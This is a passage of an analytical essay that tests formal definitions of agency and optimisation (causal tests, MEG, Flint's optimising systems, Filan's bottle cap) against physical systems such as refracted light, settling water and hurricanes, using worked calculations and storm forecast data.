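Light is a harder case, because a short description in terms of a goal predicts its path exactly. The University of Virginia's *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* states that when a ray goes from a point in air to a point in glass, any other path between them would take longer. More precisely, the travel time is stationary, meaning that a very small change to the path leaves the time almost unchanged. The time is usually a minimum, but a curved mirror can reflect light along a path that is slower than neighbouring paths.

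Nautilus' *To Save Drowning People, Ask Yourself "What Would Light Do?"* explains that the principle troubled people because it seemed to require agency. Light would have to know which path was fastest before setting out. In 1662 Claude Clerselier, defending Descartes, told Fermat that the principle was moral, not physical, and could not cause anything in nature.

Take a lamp 1 metre above a pool and a point B 1 metre below the surface, 1.628 metres to the side. Light travels 1.33 times more slowly in water than in air. If the ray crosses the surface x metres to the side of the lamp, its travel time is

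T(x) = [√(1 + x²) + 1.33 × √(1 + (1.628 − x)²)] ÷ c

where c is the speed of light in air, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond.

| Crossing point (metres from the lamp) | Travel time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.81 (straight line) | 10.021 |
| 0.90 | 9.974 |
| 1.00 | 9.955 |
| 1.10 | 9.975 |
| 1.20 | 10.036 |

The quickest path crosses at 1 metre. It is 1.6 centimetres longer than the straight line, but less of it is in the water.

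The same path follows from Snell's law, which makes no reference to B. Under this law, the sine of the angle in air is 1.33 times the sine of the angle in water, with both angles measured from the vertical. A ray that leaves the lamp at 45° reaches the surface 1 metre to the side, bends to 32.1° and travels another 0.628 metres sideways on its way down, which brings it to B. Setting the rate of change of T(x) to zero gives Snell's law, so the goal and the rule always give the same path.

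Using the rule requires knowing the direction in which a ray starts, while using the goal requires knowing where it ends. Someone trying to find out where a ray is going therefore can't use the goal, and an observer who does use it has to specify a new destination for each new ray. By Dennett's comparative test, Fermat's principle doesn't improve predictions of where light will end up, though it is very useful to someone who already knows both ends of the path.

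### Why the ray seems to look ahead

Now a slab of glass half a metre thick replaces the lower half of the water, with B at the bottom of the slab. Light travels 1.5 times more slowly in the glass than in air. The ray from the lamp to B now leaves at 45.9° instead of 45° and crosses the water's surface 3.4 centimetres further out. Its path changes even in the air, before the light reaches the glass, as if the light had anticipated the glass.

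Suppose instead that someone replaces the lamp with a laser fixed at 45°. Its ray still crosses the surface at 1 metre and bends to 32.1°. Its path changes only when it enters the glass, and it reaches the bottom 4.7 centimetres short of B.

| | Ray that joins the lamp and B | Ray launched at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Angle in air without the slab | 45.0° | 45.0° |
| Angle in air with the slab | 45.9° | 45.0° |
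| Angle in water with the slab | 32.7° | 32.1° |
| Where it ends with the slab | At B | 4.7 cm short of B |

The lamp sends light in all directions, and an observer who considers only the path to B picks out whichever ray arrives there. The slab changes which ray that is. The apparent foresight comes from this selection, just as the rock's apparent aim came from measuring only the rock that stayed. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids the mistake because it involves changing the slab and checking every ray. The rule for bending at the surface doesn't change when the slab does, so there is no arrow between the two mechanisms and no agent.

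Richard Feynman compared light to a lifeguard rescuing a swimmer, an example the University of Virginia lecture repeats. A lifeguard who runs faster than they swim saves time by covering more of the distance on the sand. If a patch of weed near the swimmer slows swimming even more, a lifeguard who knows about it should run a little further along the beach before entering the water. Unlike the laser's ray, the lifeguard changes the start of the route because of something near its end.

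Feynman also asked whether light "smells" the nearby paths and compares them, and answered that in a way it does. MIT's *Fermat's principle of least time* explains how this can happen without foresight. Light is a wave that takes every path at once, and the "smelling" is the sum of the waves that reach B. Waves on paths near the quickest one arrive almost in step and reinforce one another, while the others roughly cancel out. In the pool without the slab, green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres arrives less than half a wavelength late only if it crosses within about 0.7 millimetres of the quickest crossing point.

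The falling stone follows a similar principle. Its action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. If a 1-kilogram stone goes straight up and lands two seconds later, it rises 4.9 metres and its action is −32 joule-seconds. Lying on the ground for those two seconds would give an action of 0, and so would a flight twice as high in the same time. The goal "make the action as small as possible" therefore predicts the flight exactly, which "reach the ground" could not do. But an observer can use it only after being told where and when the stone lands, so the device description is still better for predicting the landing. Even so, the least-action goal is a much stronger alternative to the device description than the one Orseau and colleagues considered.

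### Water that finds its level

Settling water, unlike the rock and the ray, responds when conditions change. Suppose a pipe joins two basins, each with a floor area of 1 square metre, that together hold 2,000 litres of water. The water settles at a depth of 1 metre in each. If someone raises the left floor by 20 centimetres, water flows until the two surfaces are level again, with 900 litres on the left and 1,100 on the right. This division gives the water the least possible gravitational energy.

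Kenton and colleagues do not discuss such a system, but their algorithms can find an agent in it, depending on how the observer labels the variables. The observer must treat the share of water in the left basin as the policy, and the rule that relates this share to the energy as a mechanism. Raising the floor changes this mechanism, and the share responds. The share also passes the check on the decision's effects, because the water would have no tendency toward either basin if its energy were the same however it was divided, as it would be without gravity. The algorithms would then label the division of the water a decision and its energy a utility.

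By Jørgensen and colleagues' stricter definition, the water does better than the grain of sand, because the water always reaches the division with the least energy, while the grain only spent more time on the quieter side.

The water no longer counts as an agent if the variables are labelled differently. A physicist would treat the height of the floor and the amount of water on each side as ordinary variables, and the law that water flows toward the lower surface as the mechanism. That law stays the same when the floor rises, so the mechanism does not adapt to the change.

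Under Assumption 4, only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges, so the first description can be correct only if the water is an agent. But the assumption doesn't determine whether the water is an agent, just as it didn't for the grain of sand.

Kenton and colleagues describe the assumption as a weak form of the principle that causal mechanisms are independent. That principle has a good record in science, and they mention its part in the discovery of the first exoplanet known to have water in its atmosphere. But they also argue that it fails where there are agents, so we cannot tell from its general success whether the water is an exception. An experimenter could confirm that a given difference in level always produces the same flow, whatever the height of the floor. This would be good evidence that the law of flow is fixed, but not that the water's policy is the law rather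 than the share, so at this point the exclusion is a stipulation.

The account of repeated runs, in which a policy can change only between runs, gives a better reason to exclude the water. A run could consist of filling the basins, letting the water settle and draining them. If the experimenter raises the floor for just one run, the water divides into 900 and 1,100 litres during that run, as it would after a hundred such runs. Because the division changes within a run, the floor's height is an ordinary cause of it, and the experiment rules the water out as an agent. As with the mouse, though, the result depends on what counts as a run.

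A chemical equilibrium raises the same issue. Some molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that turn into each other at the same rate. If a sealed flask holds 500 of each and someone adds 100 left-handed ones, the mixture settles at about 550 of each, which undoes about half of the increase in left-handed molecules. If we treat the proportion of each form as a policy, it can respond to changes in the rates. But we can also treat the rates and present numbers as ordinary causes, and then each molecule follows a fixed law throughout. Adding molecules is not enough for the causal test under either description, because it changes the state of the flask but not the effects of being in that state.

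### Flint's optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, tries to distinguish optimising systems from other physical systems without identifying a policy. An optimising system tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it ends up at the bottom even after a push. Billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

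By this definition, the water in the basins is an optimising system and the light ray is not, since a ray deflected on its way to B does not turn back toward B. Whether the stone is one depends on the target. If a gust of wind pushes the stone off its parabola, it does not return to that path, but it still reaches the ground. "Reaching the ground" was useless for predicting the stone's path, but it is the only description of the stone that still holds after a disturbance.

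The definition also requires the target to be small compared with the basin, but whether it is small depends on how the possible states are measured. Flint uses this requirement to exclude the universe as a whole, or to count it as an extremely weak case, because nearly all of the universe's possible states are already close to the maximum disorder it tends toward. The molecules in the flask raise the same issue. If each of 1,000 molecules can be left-handed or right-handed, more than 99.8% of the possible arrangements have between 450 and 550 left-handed ones. That target contains almost every arrangement, yet it covers only a tenth of the range of possible proportions of left-handed molecules.

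Flint does not claim that every optimising system is an agent. The essay grades these systems in three ways:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. If a barrier stops the ball halfway down the valley, a robot that wants it at the bottom can lift it over.
- Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it acts on. The robot and the ball divide in this way, but a growing tree doesn't.
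- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball uphill, but no such change would make the ball roll there by itself.

Flint suggests that being able to change a system's target by making a small change to the system may point to something like the concept of an agent. This would distinguish the robot from the ball and from the water, whose target moves only if someone moves the basins. A thermostat would qualify as an agent more easily under this criterion than under the causal test, at least if a small turn of the dial counts as a small enough change.

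Kenton and colleagues object that the definition does not specify which part of an optimising system is the agent, and that retargetability helps little, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Flint would reply that often no one part can be singled out as the agent, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

### The bottle cap and the liver

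Flint was partly responding to Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which criticises definitions on which a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than no cap or a loose one would, so by these definitions it optimises the amount of water in the bottle. But Filan regards it as just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

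The objection also applies to MEG, which compares a system with a random one. If only one of eight cap shapes seals the bottle, that cap scores 2.08 nats, the same as the rock. Filan did not think the example decisive, because a cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimiser. Orseau and colleagues make this kind of comparison, so Filan expected their test to exclude the cap, while Kenton and colleagues expected it to count the rock as an agent. The two lists of goals for the rock show how either could be right.

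Filan's second example is harder to dismiss because a liver is not simple to describe. Without a liver, its owner would earn nothing, and hardly any change to what it does would raise the owner's bank balance. "It maximises the bank balance" is therefore a short description that fits well, but it seems wrong. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about means and ends guarantees that if the liver affects the balance only through its owner's health, its MEG for health is at least as high as its MEG for the bank balance, but the theorem doesn't lower the MEG for the bank balance.

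Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. If someone pulls the rock in the pipe a few centimetres upstream, the current may push it back, so the rock and the stream together would form a very weak optimising system. Flint counts the person and the economy as an optimising system but declines to say whether the liver is the part that optimises.

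Filan later found that comparing the world with and without a system can miss a real optimiser as well as find a false one. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a good Go player is trying to win. Unknown to the player, a champion will take over if the player blunders or disappears. Removing the player would make victory more likely, so the comparison fails to count the player as an optimiser. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here.

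Filan prefers a definition based on a system's inner workings, so that someone could recognise an optimiser from its program without running it, but knew of no such definition when later reviewing the bottle-cap post. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, also finds no accepted definition of optimisation. The group accepts that anything drawn toward a stable state is an optimiser and regards agents as a more interesting kind. Elsewhere Dovetail says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about changes, but the other criteria were meant to define "trying".

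### Which changes should count?

Whether a system's actual behaviour is enough to classify it as an agent depends partly on how the classification will be used. If an observer only needs to predict the system in conditions already seen, an accidental fit between goal and behaviour is as good as any other. If conditions may change, researchers could take many systems that score highly for some goal in one setting, change the setting, and see how many still score highly. If few did, a high score in one setting would be a poor basis for calling anything an agent.

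For the rock and the light ray, a prediction-based test that includes changed conditions agrees with the causal one. If the rock is tried in pipes of all eight widths, and the width is added to the graph as an input, the rock fits one time in eight. A rock of random size would do as well, so the rock's MEG is zero and it fails the test. The ray launched at 45° reaches B without the slab but misses B when the slab is in place.

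The water would pass, because it settles into the division with the least energy whatever the height of the floor. Excluding it requires a different kind of change, such as Flint's barrier. Suppose a wall 1.3 metres high replaces the pipe while both basins hold water 1 metre deep, and someone then raises the left floor by 20 centimetres. The left surface is now 20 centimetres above the right one, but the water stays where it is, even though moving 100 litres over the wall would lower its energy. A person with a bucket who wanted the surfaces level would first lift the water, moving away from the goal to reach it. If walls are among the changes that count, the water no longer responds rationally in every setting, and Jørgensen and colleagues' definition excludes it. One could reply that the water had no way over the wall, and that a person without a bucket would fail too.

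## The hurricane and what would count as its actions

A hurricane needs a continuing supply of energy, unlike settling water, which comes to rest once it is level. The hurricane gets this energy from the sea it travels across, so an observer can ask whether it goes where energy is available, just as one would ask whether an animal goes where there is food.

Nobody seems to have published the results of applying any formal criterion for agency to storm data. The scores and verdicts below are new applications of the criteria unless a source is named, and the simpler ones use made-up numbers.

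### Heat, wind and rotation

Evaporation from the warm sea powers a hurricane. Wind carries the water vapour toward the centre, where the moist air rises and the vapour condenses into rain. Condensation releases heat, which makes the air less dense and lowers the pressure at the surface. The lower pressure draws air in faster, and faster wind evaporates more water. Friction limits the process, and the temperatures of the sea and of the air above it set a maximum wind speed, called the maximum potential intensity.

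A hurricane mostly goes where larger-scale winds carry it, but the Earth's rotation also makes it drift slowly toward the pole and to the west. Rotation affects moving air more strongly further from the equator, and the storm's winds carry air toward the pole on one side and toward the equator on the other. This creates two weak circulations beside the storm, and the flow between them causes the drift.

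A hurricane also reduces its own supply of warm water, because its winds stir up colder water from below and leave a cold wake. How cold the wake gets depends on the storm's size, strength and speed and on the depth of the warm layer. Over land there is little water to evaporate, so the storm decays. *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022) describes simple intensity models that apply a fixed rate of decay once the centre is inland, and a slower one if some of the area within 111 km of the centre is still sea.

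### Where the storm ends and the wind begins

Orseau and colleagues' test starts from a system with inputs and outputs. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's position and maximum wind every six hours, so the obvious outputs are the distance and direction the centre moves and the change in maximum wind. The obvious inputs are the surrounding winds, the sea temperature and the position of land.

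"The surrounding winds" already requires a boundary. The Center runs a simple model called TAB, for "Trajectory and Beta", in which

velocity of the storm = w × (its motion at the start) + (1 − w) × (steering wind) + drift

The weight w starts at 0.85 and falls below 0.02 within a day. The steering wind is an average of the winds in a global weather model over a circle around the storm. DeMaria and colleagues first used a circle with a radius of 350 km, and some of the predicted storms moved in loops that no real storm made. The circle was so small that the average included part of the storm's own circulation. Increasing the radius to 600 km removed most of the loops and made the forecasts only slightly less accurate.

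The boundary also determines how much of the motion comes from the storm itself. In idealised simulations, the drift due to the Earth's rotation is 1 to 4 metres per second, or roughly 90 to 350 km a day. TAB works best with a drift of only 0.4 metres per second. DeMaria and colleagues explain that the global model's steering wind already includes most of the storm's effect on the winds around it. The storm therefore propels itself at up to 4 metres per second if the two side circulations count as part of it, and hardly at all if they count as part of its surroundings.

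In either case, this is the best candidate for something the storm does rather than something that happens to it. It carries the storm toward the pole, where the sea is generally colder.

### "Moves with the steering wind" against "seeks warm water"

TAB has seven adjustable numbers and does not take sea temperature as an input. It is therefore a good stand-in for a device, and "seeks warm water" is the most natural goal to compare with it. The two may predict similar tracks for much of a storm's life, since tropical winds often carry storms over warm sea. Their predictions differ when a storm recurves, turning away from the equator and then heading east.

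Hurricane Gabrielle began to strengthen in September 2025 when it reached warmer water and weaker wind shear (a difference in wind between heights, which disrupts storms), according to Blake's *Hurricane Gabrielle* (2025). Its wind peaked at 120 knots east of Bermuda. Mid-latitude winds then carried it east-northeast over cooler water, and its forward speed rose from about 11 knots to about 31. By 25 September its wind was down to 60 knots and it was no longer a tropical storm. The National Hurricane Center had predicted that Gabrielle would weaken as it travelled over increasingly cool water.

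The table gives the average errors in 48-hour forecasts of Gabrielle's position. The baseline uses the storm's position, motion and wind and the time of year, but no other data on the current weather.

| Forecast | Average error (nautical miles) | Advantage over the baseline (nats per forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 238.5 | 0 |
| TAB, steering wind from a shallow layer | 158.2 | 0.8 |
| TAB, steering wind from a medium layer | 78.0 | 2.2 |
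| Google DeepMind | 46.3 | 3.3 |
| Official forecast | 40.0 | 3.6 |

The errors come from Blake. The last column converts them to nats, assuming that they follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction and that each forecast is given the right amount of uncertainty. Under these assumptions, two forecasts with average errors e₁ and e₂ differ by 2 × ln(e₁/e₂) nats. Consecutive forecasts tend to be wrong in the same way, so the nats can't be summed over all 23 forecasts. DeMaria and colleagues treat forecasts as independent when they are 18 hours apart, which leaves about eight independent forecasts. Over those eight, the medium version of TAB is ahead of the baseline by roughly 18 nats.

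Gabrielle's path suggests how large the errors might be for a model in which storms seek warm water, though nobody has published such errors. In the 48 hours from noon on 23 September, Gabrielle travelled about 1,100 nautical miles, so a forecast that it would stay where it was, over the warmer water, would have been wrong by that distance.

Orseau and colleagues' formula gives a similar result. Gabrielle did not move south, where the warmer water generally lies, in any of the 11 six-hour steps between its peak and the end of its tropical stage. If an observer divides the compass into eight directions and counts south as the best move, assuming that the hurricane seeks warm water leaves 23.9 nats of surprise, compared with 22.9 for guessing at random among the eight directions.

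A defender of the goal hypothesis could say that Gabrielle "wanted" warm water but was too weak to resist the wind. This version is better because it predicts that storms veer slightly toward warm water as the wind carries them. But it also has to include the steering wind, so it competes with TAB only if accounting for the veer improves the forecasts.

TAB has also done well with other storms. DeMaria and colleagues found that from 2016 to 2020, the medium version's errors were on average not much larger than those of the full global model that supplies its winds. But it does much worse at long range. Its average error for Gabrielle five days ahead was 402 nautical miles, compared with 462 for the baseline.

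More elaborate forecasts also manage without a goal. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, give these average errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Baseline | Official forecast | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 |

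DeepMind's lead has since grown. Up to early September 2026, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) compared one of DeepMind's models with Europe's leading physics-based system, which runs many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. DeepMind's model gave better probabilities for a storm's location in 90% of the storms they evaluated from 2025.

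Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes training such a model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these models have no physics built into them and instead find patterns in past records.

A neural network's success at predicting a hurricane's track is weaker evidence against a goal than TAB's success. The network is a device, but a large enough device can contain a planner with a goal written into it. If storms did seek warm water, a network trained on 5,000 of them could learn to predict that too. TAB is too simple to contain such a planner, and its success shows that most of what an observer can predict about a track two days ahead follows from the wind.

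### If the output is the wind instead of the track

The result is closer if an observer takes the storm's strength as its output. One of the Center's models, which DeMaria and colleagues describe, uses the equation

dV/dt = κV − β × (V/V_max)ⁿ × V

where V is the storm's maximum wind, V_max is its maximum potential intensity, and κ is the rate at which the wind would grow if it were far below that ceiling. β is 1/24 per hour and n is 2.5. The wind stops changing when it reaches V_max × (κ/β)^(1/n). With a ceiling of 140 knots and a κ of 0.02 per hour, for example, it settles at about 104 knots. If something reduced it to 80 knots, it would start to recover at about 0.8 knots an hour.

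This is much like a thermostat returning a room to its setting, and Flint would count it as optimisation. The goal "blow as hard as conditions allow" is also a short description of this behaviour, but to predict a wind speed from it, the observer needs the same κ, β, n and V_max as the rule. The goal and the rule then make identical predictions, so, as with the mouse that follows the smell, only the observer's priors can give a reason to prefer one over the other.

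Intensity is also harder to predict. At 48 hours, the official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 had an average error of 13.1 knots, against 22.9 for a baseline that ignores the current weather. The official forecasts' advantage is about 0.6 nats per forecast, compared with 2.7 for the track. Because more uncertainty remains, attributing a goal to the hurricane could improve intensity forecasts more than track forecasts, but the uncertainty is not evidence that it would.

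### Warm water and temperature differences as targets

MEG requires a set of options for each decision. Suppose that a storm can move toward warmer or cooler water at each six-hour step, and that its hypothesized goal is to stay over warm water. If we count all 11 steps after Gabrielle's peak as moves toward cooler water, in line with Blake's account, the storm's MEG is 11 × ln 2, or 7.6 nats. MEG is unsigned, so it would be the same if every step had led toward warmer water. The signed version would be −7.6 nats.

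A longer record can lower the score. If all 21 steps before the peak had led toward warmer water, Gabrielle would have moved that way in 21 of 32 steps, and its MEG for the whole period would be only 1.6 nats. An observer who studied only the steps before the peak would report an MEG of 14.6 nats and conclude that the storm seeks warm water.

Gabrielle probably did not have two options, because it was in a strong eastward flow and nothing suggests that it could have turned round. If physics left it only one possible move at each step, its MEG for any goal could be at most ln 1, which is zero. The observer adopts the two options as a convention in order to have something to measure.

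*Aristotle, agency, aliveness* (2022) observes that a hurricane could be said to act to reduce imbalances, such as differences in temperature and pressure. It adds that most definitions of agency would still exclude hurricanes, since they have no internal representations of the world or of their goals.

A storm's MEG for this target is probably low if its track is treated as the decision. The storm carries heat from the warm sea to the cold upper air wherever it passes over warm water, so its direction makes only a modest difference. MEG can be high if wind strength is treated as the decision. If the observer distinguishes eight strengths, only the highest moves the most heat, and the storm reaches it, then MEG is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, the same as for the rock that fits its pipe.

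The observer also has to specify which temperature difference they mean. A hurricane reduces the difference between the sea and the air high above it, but it also leaves a strip of cold water in a warm sea, which increases the differences across the surface. The same storm can therefore look directed at reducing temperature differences or at creating them.

Even with the target settled, MEG requires the observer to know what other policies would have achieved. Nobody can rerun a real hurricane along another route. A modeller could move a simulated one against the wind, but only by adding an invented force, which would disturb the storm whose possible routes the modeller wanted to compare.

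### Do storms maximise dissipation?

Some physicists have proposed that a system far from equilibrium tends toward the state that produces entropy fastest among those its surroundings allow. If this is true of storms, an observer could assign every hurricane the same goal, to produce entropy as fast as possible, instead of choosing a new target for each.

As a rough estimate, if heat leaves the sea at 300 kelvins (27 °C) and the storm's outflow loses it at 200 kelvins, each joule produces 1/200 − 1/300, or 1/600, of a joule per kelvin of entropy. With those temperatures fixed, the storm produces entropy fastest when it moves the most heat, so to maximize entropy production it should be as strong as possible.

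Storms often fall short of that. In the example above, the wind settled at 104 knots, below its ceiling of 140. Friction turns wind energy into heat at a rate that rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so this storm would dissipate only about 41% as much energy per square metre as one at the ceiling. *Trend of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity under Global Warming* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which storms grew stronger as carbon emissions rose, but by notably less than the theory of maximum potential intensity predicts.

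Warm seas are also often without storms. Local 10 reported that on 10 September 2026, the usual peak of the season, the Atlantic had no named storms, and that record wind shear for the time of year would probably suppress them for another week. Calm weeks at the peak of the season are hard to reconcile with the idea that the atmosphere over a warm sea always takes the fastest route to more entropy.

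A defender of the principle can reply that shear is one of the limits set by the surroundings, and that production is still as high as those limits allow. This may be correct, but it makes the principle hard to test unless someone lists the limits before looking at the result, because any shortfall could otherwise be explained by adding another limit. The principle also needs to specify a period of time. A storm that moves the most heat today may leave a colder wake and move less tomorrow, so the storm that maximizes production over an hour may not be the one that maximizes it over a week.

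A confirmed principle would give the observer a strong candidate goal to test against the meteorologist's rules, but it would not establish that the hurricane has a goal, for the same reason that light's quickest path did not establish one for light.

### Changing the sea in a simulation

The causal criterion is whether a storm would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. To find out, modellers can change the temperature of a simulated ocean, as they routinely do. In *Effects of SST magnitude and gradient on typhoon tracks around East Asia*, Yun, Chan and Ha (2012) simulated Typhoon Maemi, which hit Korea in 2003, with the same initial weather but different sea temperatures. In one set of runs, they made the entire sea a single temperature. The table shows averages for the second day, compared with a run that used the actual sea temperatures. Lower pressure means a stronger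 storm.

| Temperature of the whole sea | Central pressure (hectopascals) | Position (kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 24.4 °C | 16.2 higher | 208 further west |
| 26.9 °C | 11.5 higher | 163 further west |
| 29.4 °C | 0.9 lower | 26 further west |
| 31.9 °C | 21.1 lower | 39 further east |
| 34.4 °C | 40.1 lower | 129 further east |

The differences grew with time. After 60 hours, a sea 7.5 degrees warmer had shifted the typhoon about 400 km east.

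The track therefore responds to the temperature of the sea, and these runs also carry out one of Kenton and colleagues' checks for whether such a response indicates agency. If a storm moves in order to get warm water, the response should disappear once its movements no longer affect how warm the water is. In a sea of uniform temperature, every direction leads to equally warm water, yet the track still shifted by hundreds of kilometres. On this evidence, the arrow from the sea's temperature to the track is not terminal, and the algorithms would not label the track a decision with warm water as its utility.

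Yun and colleagues give a physical explanation. A warmer sea makes a stronger vortex, which the southwesterly winds then carry northeast more effectively. Their evidence comes from a single typhoon, and their model reproduced its track much better than its strength.

*Response of Tropical Cyclone Tracks to Sea Surface Temperature* reports a similar experiment with ten storms from 2002 to 2007. The modellers simulated each storm with the sea 2 degrees warmer and again with it 2 degrees colder. The storms generally moved north faster in the warm runs, and some recurved only in those runs. Because the temperature change was the same everywhere, the north stayed just as much colder than the south, so the added warmth sent these storms toward colder water faster.

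One result supports the idea that the storm seeks warm water. When Yun and colleagues made the sea warmer toward the east, the typhoon drifted further east than it did with a north–south temperature difference or a uniformly warmer sea. They think this temperature pattern tilts the vortex and makes the flow around it more lopsided. A lopsided flow would explain the drift whether or not the warmer water benefited the storm, but the runs do not rule out a goal, because moving east did bring the storm to warmer water.

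Storms as a group can also appear to follow warm water even when no single storm does. Sun et al. (2018) attribute much of a shift in the location of western North Pacific storms to changes in regional sea temperature, which affect the potential for storms. If storms form and survive where conditions are favorable, their average position will move with the warm water, just as a pipe collects rocks of the right size.

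Whether the storm's *rule* changes depends on how the observer defines it. Yun and colleagues used the same equations for air and heat in every run, so if those equations are the rule, only the storm's course changed. The rule could also be defined as how the storm moves in a given wind, which did change with sea temperature. But this change still occurred when it could not bring the storm to warmer water, so even by that definition it is not evidence of a goal.

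### Cutting the storm off from its wake

Yun and colleagues prescribed the sea's temperature in all these runs, so the typhoon could not cool it. In a coupled simulation the ocean responds to the storm, so the storm can leave a wake of cooler water. Running the same storm both ways would show the wake's effect, because prescribing the sea's temperature removes the causal arrow from the storm to the sea.

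The comparison could give an awkward result if the observer treats the storm's wind as the decision and the surface temperature as the possible utility. A storm over a shallow layer of warm water soon stirs up cold water and weakens. Over a deep layer, it can stir for longer without cooling the surface much, which is why the Center's statistical models include the heat stored below the surface. The storm's typical wind should therefore respond to the depth of the warm layer in a coupled simulation, but when the surface temperature is fixed, the depth cannot matter because stirring has no effect.

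This is the pattern the causal test is designed to detect. The storm's wind is weaker where wind would cool the sea more, and this response disappears when the wind has no effect on the sea. If the observer treats the storm's typical wind as its policy and the ocean's response to stirring as a mechanism, the algorithms could label the wind a decision and the warmth of the surface a utility. The storm would then pass the test for the same reason as the grain of sand on the shaking tray.

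Jørgensen and colleagues' stricter definition does not count the hurricane as an agent, at least for the goal of keeping the sea warm, because a system with only that goal would not blow at all. Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated runs also excludes it. The storm weakens during a single run as its wake cools the water beneath it, so the depth of the warm layer is an ordinary cause and the storm does not have to learn anything between runs.

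The hurricane's track therefore fails the causal test even when the observer labels the variables generously. Its wind fails only if the observer labels them as a physicist would or requires a rational response.

### Dependence on the sea and regulation of it

A hurricane meets the individuality condition in *Defining Agency* about as well as a candle flame does. Its wind, evaporation, rising air and low pressure each depend on another and make another possible, and each would run down without the rest. The hurricane has no membrane, but its parts are more distinct than a flame's.

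Babcock and McShea argue that a hurricane has some agency, based on its eye and eyewall (the ring of storm clouds around the eye). Warm air rising from the ocean directs the storm from outside, which in their view gives it no more agency than a rock falling down a well. But once the eye and eyewall have formed, the storm's much larger rotation directs them from within the storm. They add that the storm uses warm air as energy to form and maintain itself. Their argument is conceptual and involves no calculation, and it does not depend on whether the eyewall helps the storm survive.

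The conditions for the source of an interaction and for its norm are harder to assess. The wind changes how quickly the sea evaporates, so the storm affects its own energy supply. More evaporation gives it more energy, but the same wind also brings up cold water, which weakens it. Whether the storm appears to sustain or weaken itself therefore depends on which of these effects the observer counts.

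Regulation would require a helpful effect that also compensates for changes in the surroundings, as when a thermostat runs its heater for longer in colder weather. A hurricane instead draws less heat from the sea when the sea turns colder. In the intensity equation, if κ stays the same and the ceiling falls by 20%, the wind also settles 20% lower, without any compensation. The storm's recovery from 80 knots to 104 shows only that it returns to whatever level its surroundings support.

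The hurricane's movements do not protect it either. Yun and colleagues note earlier findings that differences in friction, heat and moisture between land and sea tend to make storms drift toward land, where hurricanes decay fastest.

The end of Gabrielle is the best evidence on the other side. After the storm lost its tropical character, its wind fell to 55 knots, then rose again to 65 on 27 September. DeMaria and colleagues explain that a storm that leaves the tropics can draw energy from the contrast between neighbouring masses of warm and cold air. After losing one source of energy, Gabrielle lasted a little over three more days, apparently with the help of a different one, which would seem resourceful in an animal.

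But the middle-latitude winds carried Gabrielle to those air masses, and Blake's account gives no reason to think it would have taken a different path if they had been useless to it. Meteorologists also classify what remains after such a transition as a different type of storm, so anyone crediting Gabrielle with finding new fuel must first decide that it was still the same individual.

By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, storms would probably count as having valuable information about the sea. If a set of hurricanes were randomly reassigned to places on the ocean, many would end up over cold water and die sooner. As with flames, this is because storms occur where they can survive, which does not require them to regulate anything. On the self-maintenance view, a hurricane depends on and affects its exchange with the sea, but there is no good evidence that it regulates that exchange.

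### What would settle the case

The easiest test uses existing records. Someone could add a single term to TAB that pulls each storm toward the side with warmer water, fit its strength on past seasons, and forecast storms from later ones. If the errors do not fall, knowing where the warm water is does not improve track prediction. Smaller errors would show that storms lean toward warm water, but a lopsided vortex could still be the cause.

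A simulation could distinguish between those explanations. A modeller could place a storm in weak steering winds with warmer water on one side, and adjust the total heat so that the storm receives the same amount wherever it goes. The vortex would still be lopsided, but moving toward the warmer side would no longer help the storm. If the storm still moved that way, the movement would be a by-product of the heating, as the drift over a uniform sea seems to be. If it no longer did, its track would pass the check that it has so far failed.

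To test for regulation, a modeller could thin the warm layer in a coupled simulation and see whether the storm offsets the loss, for example by moving off its own wake sooner. The modeller would then repeat the run with a wake that follows the storm, so that moving faster brings no benefit. If the storm sped up only when doing so helped, proponents of the self-maintenance view would have a reason to reconsider. Babcock and McShea would have no reason to change their verdict either way, because they already count the larger rotation's control of the eyewall as a small degree of agency.
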